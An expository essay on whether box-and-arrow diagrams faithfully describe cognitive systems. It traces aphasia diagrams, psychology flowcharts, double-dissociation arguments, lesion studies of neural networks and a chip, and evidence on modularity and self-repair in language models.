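# Modular and interactive cognitive architectures: whether a box-and-arrow diagram shows how a system works

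## What a box-and-arrow diagram claims

A box-and-arrow diagram represents a system as labelled parts (the boxes) joined by routes for information (the arrows). Neurologists have drawn the language areas of the brain this way since the nineteenth century. Psychologists began using such diagrams for memory and attention in the 1950s and 1960s, and AI designers use them for their programs. The diagrams are easy to follow, but few come with an explanation of how literally to take them.

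Take a delivery robot that works in the corridors of a hospital. Its designer draws three boxes in a row, perceive, decide and act, with one arrow from perceive to decide and another from decide to act. A reader who takes the drawing literally will believe four things about the robot:

1. The boxes are separate parts. An engineer can replace or break one and leave the other two much as they were.
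2. Information keeps to the arrows. Anything about the corridor that reaches act has come through decide.
3. Processing follows the drawn order. Perceive finishes with a camera picture, then decide chooses, then act turns the wheels.
4. Each box does what its label says. The choosing, in particular, happens in decide.

A single diagram suggests all four claims, but a machine can satisfy some without the others. Suppose the designer used one trained network for both the "perceive" and "decide" boxes. The control program uses the network to label the camera image, gets back "person ahead", and then uses the same network to choose a response to that label. The label travels only along the arrow, the steps run in the drawn order, and each step does its job. But the two boxes are not separate parts, so retraining the network to recognise wheelchairs may also change the robot's decisions.

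In another version of the robot, each box has its own program, and perceive also writes the width of the corridor to a file that act reads when it sets the speed. The diagram is right about the separate parts, their order and their labels, but it omits the route through the file. Someone who monitored only the data passing along the arrows would not find out why the robot slows down in narrow places.

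Without the file, the decide stage can start choosing from a half-finished description while perceive is still processing the picture, and act can start turning the wheels before decide has finished choosing. Information still moves only from perceive to decide to act, but the stages no longer run one after another as drawn, so a correction from perceive can arrive after the robot has moved.

The labels can be wrong even when the boxes and arrows are right. Suppose the designer trained perceive on whether trips went well, and it learned to output "clear" whenever going on was the better choice and "blocked" whenever stopping was, regardless of what stood in the corridor. Decide just turns "clear" into go and "blocked" into stop. The box labeled perceive now makes the choice, so an engineer who rewrites decide to make the robot more cautious is working on the wrong part.

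Invented cases like these show that the four claims are independent, but we need evidence to know how often real brains and programs violate each one. Each violation matters because it makes a prediction about the effect of changing the system wrong. We can call a diagram faithful if its boxes, arrows, order and labels match the running system well enough to predict what interventions on it will do.

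### The diagram makers

The early diagrams of this kind came out of the study of aphasia, the disturbance of language by brain damage. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined a patient who understood speech but could say almost nothing except "tan". An autopsy showed damage in the left frontal lobe. In 1874 Carl Wernicke, then an assistant physician in Breslau, described patients who spoke fluently but with many errors and understood little. The critical damage was further back, in the upper part of the temporal lobe. Wernicke drew a diagram with a pathway joining the two areas, and used it to predict that a patient with both areas intact but the pathway cut would understand speech but make errors in the sounds of words and have trouble repeating them. Neurologists later described such patients, and the disorder is now called conduction aphasia.

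Some other patients could repeat sentences that they could not understand, which should not happen if understanding and repeating both depend on the same two areas and the path between them. The German physician Ludwig Lichtheim added a third centre to deal with such cases, and published the result in *On Aphasia* (1885). *A historical perspective on the neurobiology of speech and language* describes his diagram as having a pole A for hearing words, a pole M for the movements of speech, and a pole B for concepts (*Begriff* in German). Repetition runs straight from A to M, while understanding needs the link from A to B.

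Smith (2002) points out in *Lecturer's Précis* that the scheme is attractive because damage to each centre or pathway alone produces a different syndrome.

| Damage | Syndrome | What the patient can and cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Centre A | Wernicke's aphasia | Speaks fluently with many errors; understands and repeats poorly |
| Centre M | Broca's aphasia | Speaks haltingly and repeats poorly; understands fairly well |
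| Pathway between A and M | Conduction aphasia | Understands; makes sound errors and repeats poorly |
| Pathway from A to B | Transcortical sensory aphasia | Understands poorly; repeats normally |
| Pathway from B to M | Transcortical motor aphasia | Understands and repeats; produces little speech unprompted |
| Pathway from the ear to A | Subcortical sensory aphasia (pure word deafness) | Cannot understand or repeat speech; speaks normally |

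This is real evidence, but it supports some of the four claims more than others. A patient who can repeat speech without understanding it is evidence for separate parts and for a route that bypasses B. The case is almost no evidence about order, because a cut pathway does not show whether A finishes before M begins. The label on B was doubtful from the start. Smith notes that Lichtheim redrew B later in the same paper as a set of linked conceptual centres.

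It could be hard to determine whether even a single arrow belonged in a diagram. Adolf Kussmaul, a contemporary of Lichtheim's, had drawn an arrow from concepts directly to the store of word sounds, which Lichtheim's diagram lacked. Lichtheim tested for this route by showing objects to a patient with Broca's aphasia and asking him to squeeze the examiner's hand once for each syllable in the object's name. The patient failed. Lichtheim reasoned that someone with an intact store of word sounds and a direct route to it should have succeeded, so he rejected Kussmaul's arrow. But counting syllables may require a person to articulate the word, silently or aloud, which a patient with Broca's aphasia cannot do properly. If so, the patient's failure is not evidence against the arrow, because Lichtheim was wrong to assume that the store of word sounds contains everything needed to count syllables.

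Lichtheim's diagram also could not produce one syndrome, in which patients understand and repeat normally but cannot find the names of things. He saw this, doubted that the syndrome belonged with the other aphasias, and proposed dropping the term for it.

Henderson (1992), in *Sigmund Freud and the diagram-maker school of aphasiology*, describes Freud's 1891 monograph on aphasia as an early attack on the diagram makers. Freud argued against any division of functions within the language regions of the left hemisphere, and suggested that the traditional syndromes were artefacts. The name "diagram makers" stuck because the English neurologist Henry Head titled a chapter *The diagram makers* (1926). Head wrote that Wernicke and his contemporaries had to "lop and twist their cases" to fit their hypotheses.

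Head's complaint is about the handling of evidence. It would be a good complaint even if the boxes existed, so it doesn't show that they don't. His alternative fared worse than the diagrams did. *Henry Head (1861–1940) and his importance for neurology* judges Head's own concepts of aphasia to be partly self-contradictory, and adds that he knew his "word centres" overlapped with the areas of Broca and Wernicke. Neurologists had, however, used a diagram to predict conduction aphasia before they found it.

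A less famous criticism seems more damaging. *From the Diagram-Makers to Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1988), the opening chapter of a book by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, notes that the early investigators examined a lesion precisely after death but described only vaguely what the patient had been unable to do. Often the description was little more than a bald clinical opinion. The investigators therefore knew where the damaged box was but had only a rough idea of what it did.

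### Flowcharts in psychology

The diagrams that psychologists drew after the Second World War look similar but have different origins. In 1958 Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist, represented attention as a filter that screens sensory information before it reaches later processing. Ten years later Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin represented memory as three stores, a sensory register, a short-term store and a long-term store, with information passing between them. These boxes stood for steps in handling information, and psychologists could draw them without saying where in the head they were.

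In *Plastic Diagrams*, Joseph Dumit traces this style of drawing to computing. In 1947 Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann invented flow diagrams to keep track of a running program. Their machine could jump between instructions and overwrite them while running, so a programmer couldn't tell what it would do by reading the code from top to bottom. The lines in their diagrams showed control, meaning which instruction the machine executes next.

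George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram brought such diagrams into psychology with *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). Their basic unit was a loop that tests a condition, acts if the test fails, and tests again. They also asked what could flow along the arrows, a question Dumit has not seen repeated in the scientific literature. They gave three answers. If energy flows, as in nerve impulses, each arrow has to match a physical structure. If information flows, events at the two ends only have to be correlated. Or the arrow might mark the passing of control, which means only that one step follows another. Their example of control was a reader going through the page numbers under an index entry in order, although nothing passes from one number to the next.

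An arrow can stand for a route or for an order, and a single diagram may switch between the two. Miller and his co-authors thought that in a simple reflex an arrow stands for both at once. For more complicated behaviour, they often let it mean only control, the order in which steps are carried out.

Box-and-arrow diagrams soon left out the order of operations. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, praised Atkinson and Shiffrin's work in 1972 but objected that it lacked a control structure, meaning whatever fixes which operations the system can perform and when, as a programming language does for a program. Without one, he argued, the theorist could assemble a separate model for each task, and there would always be another way the task might have been done. A 1969 version of the memory diagram has a box for control processes, connected to the others by dotted lines. Dumit compares it with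 a later copy, used on Wikipedia, that omits this box and shows only the memory stores. By then psychologists and AI researchers had a word for this fault, "boxology", which one definition credited to the psychologist Stuart Sutherland describes as "the ostentatious display of flow-diagrams as a substitute for thought".

### Architecture, module, interaction

Newell wanted what is now called a cognitive architecture, a fixed arrangement of memories, processes and connections meant to support many kinds of thought, in a person or a program. A cognitive model usually covers only one task, such as learning a list of words. The architecture limits which models a theorist may build, and Newell thought the memory diagram lacked such a limit.

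A module is a part that does a specific job and can be changed or damaged with little effect on the others. This separation comes in degrees. Herbert Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" when the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them.

People use "module" for at least three things. An anatomical module is a piece of tissue, such as Broca's area as Broca described it. A functional module is a process defined by what it does, and its machinery may be spread across the brain. A software module is a unit of code that other code uses through a declared interface, so a programmer can rewrite its inside without changing the rest. A system can have modules in one sense but not another. The hospital robot with one network behind two boxes, for example, may have two software modules that both call that network, but no separable machinery for seeing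 and choosing. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the functional sense without insisting on a precise location in the brain. He made it much stricter by asking for informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information held elsewhere in the system while it works.

Processing is interactive when parts influence one another in both directions before any of them has finished. For example, a reader may use a guess at a word to make out a smudged letter, while the clear letters narrow down the word. A system is asynchronous when it runs without a shared fixed order, so that events determine which part acts next. A system can have one of these properties without the other. Two programs that pass half-finished results back and forth in strict alternation are interactive but not asynchronous. A smoke detector that triggers a sprinkler whenever it detects smoke is asynchronous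 but not interactive, because the sprinkler sends nothing back.

### Three attitudes to the drawing

People who draw or criticise these diagrams differ over what a diagram is for, and they often talk past one another as a result.

Some hold that the diagram describes the mechanism, as Wernicke did. According to *Assessing Kurt Goldstein's lasting influence in the neuropsychology of language*, he intended his early drawing mainly to illustrate the idea that the most basic aspects of language could be localised in gross anatomy. The brain-imaging researchers whom Dumit observed in the 1990s took the same attitude. He watched a psychiatrist and four colleagues prepare a grant proposal on a reading disorder by sketching and correcting each other's flowcharts, in which every box stood for both an area of the brain and a mental step. They asked which circuits were involved, but never whether the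 brain had circuits. Dumit also found that their image-processing software was built on the assumption that activity came from small, distinct regions with gaps between them. The images were therefore weaker evidence for separate parts than they looked, though the circuits may still be real.

Others think the diagram hides the interaction that produces the system's behavior. The philosopher Tim van Gelder, who set out the dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science in 1998, would describe a mind with equations for how its whole state changes over time, where a change in any one aspect depends on the others. Jeffrey Elman took a similar view of language. In his networks, a word is a region in the space of states the system can occupy, and the network has no separate store of dictionary entries. On this view, a box drawn around part of the system cuts across dependencies that an explanation has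 to describe.

The remaining view is that the diagram summarizes functions and shouldn't be expected to map onto parts. Miller, Galanter and Pribram took this view for most of their book. In its weakest form, they wrote, their loop means only that an organism constantly guides its actions by the results of various tests. When they turned to the brain, they disagreed among themselves, and Pribram insisted on something more biological than a computer. They wrote that they were almost persuaded that one could write the names of brain parts on slips of paper, draw two at random, call one the memory and the other the processing unit, and find some evidence that the choice was right.

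People have read Wernicke's own drawing in more than one of these ways. Later defenders of the diagram makers have said that the makers used their diagrams to teach and to generate hypotheses, and never took them for accurate pictures of the brain. That is hard to reconcile with what Wernicke was trying to illustrate. If the diagram describes a mechanism, a patient with the wrong pattern of symptoms counts against it. A functional summary can hold even if nothing in the brain corresponds to one of its boxes, but it gives a surgeon no grounds for predicting what a particular lesion will do.

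## Whether the boxes are separate parts

Parts can be more or less separate. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) illustrated near decomposability with a building. Its outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are at almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building has one temperature.

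The smallest version of the building, with two rooms of two cubicles each, shows why. Suppose heat flows between two cubicles in proportion to their difference in temperature, at a rate a within a room and a much lower rate b between rooms. For cubicle 1, which shares a room with cubicle 2:

dT₁/dt = a(T₂ − T₁) + b(T₃ − T₁) + b(T₄ − T₁)

Subtracting the matching equation for cubicle 2 shows that the difference between the two cubicles shrinks at rate 2(a + b). Averaging the two equations shows that the difference between the rooms shrinks at rate 4b. If a is a hundred times b, the first rate is about fifty times the second, so if a difference between neighbouring cubicles takes six minutes to halve, a difference between the rooms takes about five hours. The averaged equation also depends only on the other room's average temperature, so which cubicle next door is warmer doesn't matter.

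In the short run, each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior. Whether two boxes are separate can therefore depend on the timescale. The hospital robot's perceive and decide boxes might be nearly independent while it crosses a corridor, but closely tied over the months in which an engineer trains them together.

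Simon expected most complex systems to have this hierarchical form. Real systems also have connections that cut across the hierarchy. Simon thought these matter less, but a later commentary on his paper, also titled *The architecture of complexity*, describes that view as a hope.

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson turned the idea into a scale in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). At one end are aggregative systems, in which each part makes its own contribution and the arrangement hardly matters, as with the weight of a heap of stones. Next are nearly decomposable systems, whose parts work mostly by their own internal rules, but whose arrangement determines what the whole does, as on an assembly line. In an integrated system, the parts influence each other so strongly that nobody could work out what one part does by studying it alone. Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposition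 as a research strategy. Scientists assume that a system can be divided into separate parts because they have to start somewhere, and they may find out much later that the assumption was wrong.

### The argument from double dissociation

The classic evidence for separate parts of the mind is the double dissociation. In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from both temporal lobes of an epileptic patient known as H.M. Afterwards he could repeat a string of digits about as well as anyone, but he formed almost no new lasting memories. Around 1970 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described K.F., who could reliably repeat only one or two digits that he had heard, yet whose long-term learning was normal. Many psychologists took the two patients together as evidence that the short-term and long-term stores in Atkinson and Shiffrin's diagram are separate parts. (K.F. was awkward for the arrow between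 them, because information was reaching his long-term store although his short-term store barely worked.)

H.M. alone would have shown much less. Perhaps both tasks draw on one resource and lasting memory needs more of it, so that damage ruins lasting memory first. K.F. rules this out, because the same task cannot be both the more demanding and the less demanding of the two. To get from there to separate parts, however, the argument needs four premises:

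1. Before their injuries the two patients had the same architecture.
2. The injuries took something away and did not lead the brain to build new parts.
3. The parts that the injuries missed carried on working as before.
4. A system without a separate part for each task would not break in both of these ways.

In the 1980s, Alfonso Caramazza defended versions of the first three assumptions as necessary for anyone who wants to learn about normal minds from single patients. The first seems reasonable for most adults. The second is less safe for a patient tested years after a stroke. Shallice himself warned about the fourth in his 1988 book. If modules exist, damage should produce double dissociations. It does produce them, but this does not prove that modules exist, and Shallice listed several other kinds of system that might break in the same way.

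### Networks that break like patients

Martha Farah disputed the third premise, which she named the locality assumption, in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994). She argued that if parts of the brain constantly influence one another, damage to one will change what the others do, so a patient's remaining abilities are not simply those of the normal system with one box removed.

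One of Farah's cases was knowledge of living things. Warrington and Shallice's patient J.B.R. identified 90% of pictures of inanimate objects but only 6% of pictures of living things. Other patients have the reverse problem. Farah and James McClelland had built a network that could show either problem, even though it didn't have the boxes of the obvious diagram, one for living things and another for everything else. It stored meanings in 60 visual units, for how things look, and 20 functional units, for what they do. They estimated from dictionary definitions that visual descriptions outnumber functional ones by 7.7 to 1 for living things but by only 1.4 to 1 for nonliving things, and they gave the network's concepts the same proportions. The network did worse on living things when they removed visual units, and worse on nonliving things when they removed functional units.

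Damage to the visual units also made the network worse at retrieving what living things do, although the functional units were intact. Each living thing had few functional units, and these needed activity from the visual units to settle into the right pattern. A neuropsychologist who assumed locality would have concluded that the lesion had damaged the functional store too.

Farah and McClelland's network still has two parts, so someone who inferred separate parts from the dissociation would be right that they exist but wrong about what they do. David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) describes a harder case for that inference. Some people with brain damage read concrete words such as "table" much better than abstract ones such as "truth", and at least one patient, C.A.V., had the opposite pattern. Plaut studied a network that he and Shallice had built to read words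 aloud by way of their meanings. A direct route from a word's letters activated features of its meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" units then pulled the rough result towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Concrete words had about 18 features each and abstract words about 5. The extra features gave the clean-up loop more information to use, so it learned to help concrete words most. Damage to the direct route impaired abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up loop impaired concrete words more. Yet the network used both the direct route and the loop for every word, so neither was dedicated to one kind of word.

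Plaut also repeated lesions of the same size in the same place, choosing the damaged connections at random each time. The results varied enough to cast doubt on conclusions drawn from one striking case.

Cognitive neuropsychologists reply, among other things, that Plaut's network does have parts. The direct route and the clean-up loop are different sets of connections with different jobs, and the dissociation was correctly taken as evidence that the two lesions had damaged different parts. I think this is right, and it limits what Plaut showed. His network refutes the inference from a dissociation between concrete and abstract words to a separate box for each. It does not show that damage to no particular place in a uniform system would impair concrete words more in some cases and abstract words more in others.

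In *Connectionist Modelling* (1995), John Bullinaria and Nick Chater damaged networks that had learned a mixture of regular cases and exceptions. They argued that dissociations in both directions came from using small networks, where a single connection can matter a great deal. Larger networks lost the exceptions before the regular cases.

The philosopher Martin Davies made a more general reply in *Double Dissociation: Understanding Its Role in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2010). He wrote that the argument from double dissociation is an inference to the best explanation and was never meant as a proof. Farah's and Plaut's networks add rival explanations, and separate modules have to account for the data better than these do. The method survives on this view, but a double dissociation supports separate boxes only to the extent that someone has built the rival systems and found that they fit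 the patients' impairments less well.

### Lesions on a chip with a known design

Nobody can check an analysis of a brain against a known right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that powered early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know this chip's parts, which include registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a decoder that interprets instructions. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

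Jonas and Kording disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each of the three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining transistors, fewer than 400, each stopped one or two games when disabled. Some stopped only *Donkey Kong* and others stopped only *Space Invaders*, which is a textbook double dissociation.

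But the chip has no part for *Donkey Kong*. The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as those that add two digits, and the games probably differed in which of these circuits they used in their first moments of play. The lesions correctly showed that some transistors matter for one game and not another, but they recovered none of the boxes on the engineers' diagram.

The choice of tasks explains much of this failure. A game is a program that runs on the chip and uses nearly every part of it. An investigator who had tested single instructions, such as "add" and "store", would have had a better chance of finding the arithmetic unit, but would have chosen those tasks only if they already suspected that the chip executes instructions. Psychologists choose their tasks from everyday categories such as reading, naming and remembering, and have no guarantee that these are closer to the brain's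 basic operations than to complex activities that combine many of them, as a game does on the chip.

### Separate wiring, mixed jobs

If lesions can suggest boxes that don't exist, we might look for the real ones in the wiring. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tried this with a network whose wiring they controlled. It had two halves of 100 neurons each. Every neuron was connected to all the others in its half, but the experimenters allowed only a fraction p of the possible connections between the halves. Each half saw its own handwritten digit, and the whole network had to report one digit or the other, depending on whether the two were of the same parity (both odd or both even). This task suits a division of labour, because each half can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit for odd or even.

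A standard measure of modular wiring, Q, compares the connections inside groups with the number expected if the wiring were random. For two equal halves

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

which runs from 0, when everything connects to everything, to 0.5, when the halves have no contact. Béna and Goodman then measured what each half could do. One of their tests, for example, retrained a small readout to see how well a half could recognise its own digit compared with the other half's. At Q = 0.35, which corresponds to about 18% of the possible cross-connections, they found little or no specialisation. On two of their three measures it appeared only above Q = 0.49, with under 1% of the cross-connections left.

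Béna and Goodman (2025) tested a later version with smaller halves in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* and again found only weak specialisation at Q above 0.4. The halves specialised more when they had few neurons and few connections to spare, when each had its own input, and when the two digits varied independently. If one digit usually predicted the other, a half could use information about either. Specialisation also rose and fell within a single run as information crossed between the halves. These are toy networks, and brains may meet these conditions more often. But the results mean that a map of connections cannot by itself justify functional boxes. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the biological example of the worm *C. elegans*, whose complete wiring diagram was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

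Networks can also have separate parts that do the same job. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. They then searched for the smallest set of weights that each addition needed. The two sets hardly overlapped, so the networks had mostly learned addition separately for each pair instead of reusing it. In one type of recurrent network, deleting the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on it to 2% and left accuracy on the second at 100%, and deleting the weights for the second had the reverse effect. A neuropsychologist who saw such a clear double dissociation would be right to draw two boxes, but might be tempted to label them with different functions when both do addition.

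### Brain-like divisions in language models

The largest recent test of this kind looked for divisions of the human brain inside language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Brain imaging in people links each domain to a different network of regions, but the researchers acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested directly against brain responses.

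To find the neurons behind a task, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different answers. "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". The direct way to test a neuron is to run the model on the first prompt, overwrite that neuron's activation with its value from the second, and see how far the answer shifts. With more than a million neurons in each model, this would take far too many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the shifts at once. Each neuron gets a score:

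score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. A neuron scores high only if it responds differently to "key" and "keys" and its activation affects the choice of verb. The method assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which can be misleading when the change is large, so Han and colleagues followed it with real interventions.

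They first took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and compared the lists. The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. When a clustering program grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups nearly matched the four domains.

These percentages are the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. For two tasks in the same domain, 12.9% means that lists of 2,000 neurons have about 460 in common, or 23% of each list. That is hard to reconcile with each domain being one box that all its tasks pass through. A domain looks more like a cluster of tasks with partly shared machinery. Across domains, 3.0% means about 115 shared neurons, where chance would give a handful, so the domains aren't completely separate either.

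The boundary also depends on how many top-ranked neurons the lists include. With the top 5%, overlap is 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, so the ratio falls from 4.3 to 1.4. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but two random lists of this size would overlap by only a few per cent, so most of the overlap across domains is not due to chance.

The researchers overwrote the top neurons for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different ones. Overwriting language neurons had the most selective effect, lowering accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks from other domains. For social reasoning, the losses were 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

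Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording could explain the pattern. In GPT-2 small, an old model that fails the reasoning tasks, language was separate from the three kinds of reasoning, but those were not separate from one another. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-2 small mostly favoured the same answer for both prompts in a pair, so the method had little to detect. The researchers also compared the prompts directly using a measure of sentence similarity, which recovered some of the four-way grouping, but the neurons recovered much more.

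The kind of overwriting affects the results more than the headline figures suggest. In the main experiment, the replacement values came from an alternative version of the task under test with a different right answer, so they push the model towards a specific mistake. On one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also tried two gentler methods, setting each neuron to its average activation or to zero. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

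| Neurons overwritten | Values from the alternative prompt | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The pattern of selective damage appears with every method, which is good evidence that the four domains draw on different neurons. But a brain lesion is more like silencing neurons (the last column) than feeding false information through them (the first). When the researchers silenced the top neurons for a physical reasoning task, the model still did nearly as well on the other physical tasks. Feeding false information through these neurons can mislead the model, which shows that they affect its answers but not that it needs them. Han and colleagues prefer this method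 because zeros and averages can put a network into states it never enters in normal use. That is a fair reason to distrust a large effect from zeroing, but it is less helpful for explaining a small one.

### Models that repair themselves

When removing neurons has only a small effect, those neurons may never have contributed much, or other parts of the system may have made up for the loss. Researchers have observed this kind of compensation in language models.

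In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", largely to three attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. When they disabled all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before now copied the name.

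Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same thing on a larger scale and named it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts, later layers compensated. The model had not been trained with parts switched off at random, which would have taught it to cope with missing parts. They also found that removing a layer usually affected only a few of the later ones. The layers are therefore loosely coupled, much as Simon would expect, but the locality assumption fails for them.

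Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda looked for the causes of self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes, on ordinary text, and found that the rest of the model commonly compensated, but only partially and erratically. On some prompts it overcompensated. They identified two causes. The first is that a model rescales its internal signal to a standard size before it produces its answer. Removing a head can make the signal smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. This alone can restore up to 30% of the head's direct contribution, without any spare part taking over. The second is a small set of neurons that normally suppress the head's output, and suppress less when that output is missing.

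Self-repair violates the third premise of the double dissociation argument in a system where researchers can observe it directly. It mostly makes parts harder to find, since removing a component that normally does a job can have no visible effect. Self-repair may explain some of the small numbers in the right-hand columns of Han and colleagues' table. Testing this would require recording how the remaining neurons change after each ablation.

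### Parts that are not made of neurons

All the tests so far on trained networks assume that a part is a set of neurons or connections, but this may be the wrong unit. Suppose task 1 depends on the sum of two neurons' activations and task 2 depends on the difference. Silencing either neuron hurts both tasks, but removing only the sum from their joint activity would hurt task 1 and spare task 2. The separable parts of this network are therefore the sum and the difference, rather than the individual neurons.

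Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such parts at three levels. The strictest level only allows dividing the neurons into groups. The next allows rotating the axes used to describe the network's activity, as in the example of the sum and the difference. The loosest allows a general linear map, whose axes need not be at right angles and which can stretch some directions more than others. At each level, they used a computer to look for a split in which one portion of the activity is enough for task 1 and another is enough for task 2.

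They scored a split by removing each portion in turn while the network was running. The score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended losses, and negative results count as zero. It is close to 1 only for a perfect double dissociation.

The main test used recurrent networks of 256 units that had learned 11 simple tasks, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. The results depended on the function that each unit applied to its input. Dividing the neurons into groups scored 0.59 with a function called softplus, but 0.00 with tanh, which flattens out at both ends. A rotation raised the tanh score to 0.37, and a general linear map raised it to 0.47, although earlier researchers had concluded from findings like the 0.00 score that tanh networks are not modular. With the linear map,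 the smaller of the two intended losses exceeded the larger side effect by 47 points.

Saha and colleagues have good evidence against the simple form of the objection that the optimiser made the parts, as a sufficiently flexible search might do in anything. In ten networks trained on a different pair of tasks, judging motion and judging colour, the learned maps scored 0.26 on average. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps learned from shuffled answers scored 0.01. The search also failed, as it should, for pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, where the best score at any setting was about 0.05. The researchers kept the version of each map that looked best on a stand-in for the final score, which favours finding a split, but they measured the final score on fresh trials.

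The evidence from ablation covers only the recurrent networks. The abstract says that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, also dissociate "under subspace ablation", but the researchers report only retrieval results for those models. They took a picture, found its nearest neighbours within one portion of the model's activity, and counted how many shared its content or its style. In a vision model called Swin-Base, the style portion was 16 times better than the content portion at finding pictures in the same style. This shows that the information is separable, but not that the model uses it separately, and the researchers name tests of behaviour as the next step.

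This gap can be wide. In the motion and colour networks, they also found one direction of activity that tracked the motion evidence well and another that tracked the colour evidence, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Whether a split found by optimisation divides a system into separate parts depends partly on what one intends to do to the system. A stroke destroys neighbouring cells, and a failed chip disables whole units. The tanh network has no separate parts for damage of this kind, so predictions from a two-box diagram would be wrong. The two boxes are useful to an engineer who can read and edit the whole pattern of activity through the learned map, because she can use the map to find them and disable one task while largely sparing the other.

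The two portions would be parts in Simon's sense only if activity in each portion influenced that portion much more strongly than it influenced the other, and Saha and colleagues did not measure this. They also looked for each split using only one pair of tasks. Eleven tasks make 55 pairs, and the portion that serves a task may differ from one pair to another. If it does, a researcher could draw a good two-box diagram for some of the pairs and still have no single diagram of the network.

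## Whether information keeps to the arrows

A missing arrow in a diagram also implies that information doesn't flow along that route. The hospital robot's diagram has no arrow from decide back to perceive, which suggests that the robot labels a picture the same way whatever it is about to do. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether the human mind lacks connections like this one, and many start from Jerry Fodor's case for informational encapsulation in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983).

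### Fodor's argument from illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length end in pairs of fins. On one line the fins fold back like arrowheads, and on the other they spread outwards. The line with outward fins looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both lines and is sure they are equal. Fodor concluded that the process responsible for how the lines look cannot use that belief, although the rest of the person's mind can.

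The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features by which Fodor characterised modules, including speed, mandatory operation and characteristic patterns of breakdown. He gave encapsulation the most weight, partly because it would explain some of the others. An encapsulated system uses only its own small store of information, so it can be fast because it doesn't have to search everything the person knows. It should also be safer, since an animal whose expectations determined what it saw would miss an unexpected predator. Fodor limited the claim to perception and language. He thought reasoning and planning were not encapsulated, because almost any fact can matter to a decision.

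The illusion is good evidence that one belief fails to correct one appearance, but much weaker evidence that no belief affects any appearance, which is what a missing arrow implies. Knowledge could also weaken the illusion without removing it. If knowing that the lines are equal made the difference between them look a tenth smaller, they would still look unequal, and most people would report that knowing had made no difference.

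Paul Churchland also objected, in 1988, that experience can alter perception. Illusions such as the Müller-Lyer can weaken with practice, and people who wear lenses that invert the visual field learn to get around in them. Fodor replied that he had never denied this. He claimed that a belief cannot immediately change how things look, which is compatible with change over weeks of training. The reply is fair, but it narrows the claim. A diagram with no arrow from belief to vision might be accurate over a few seconds but omit an influence that takes weeks to appear.

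The argument from speed is the least convincing. A perceptual system could use a few relevant facts without a slow search through everything a person knows, and a good guess about what is coming might even save time.

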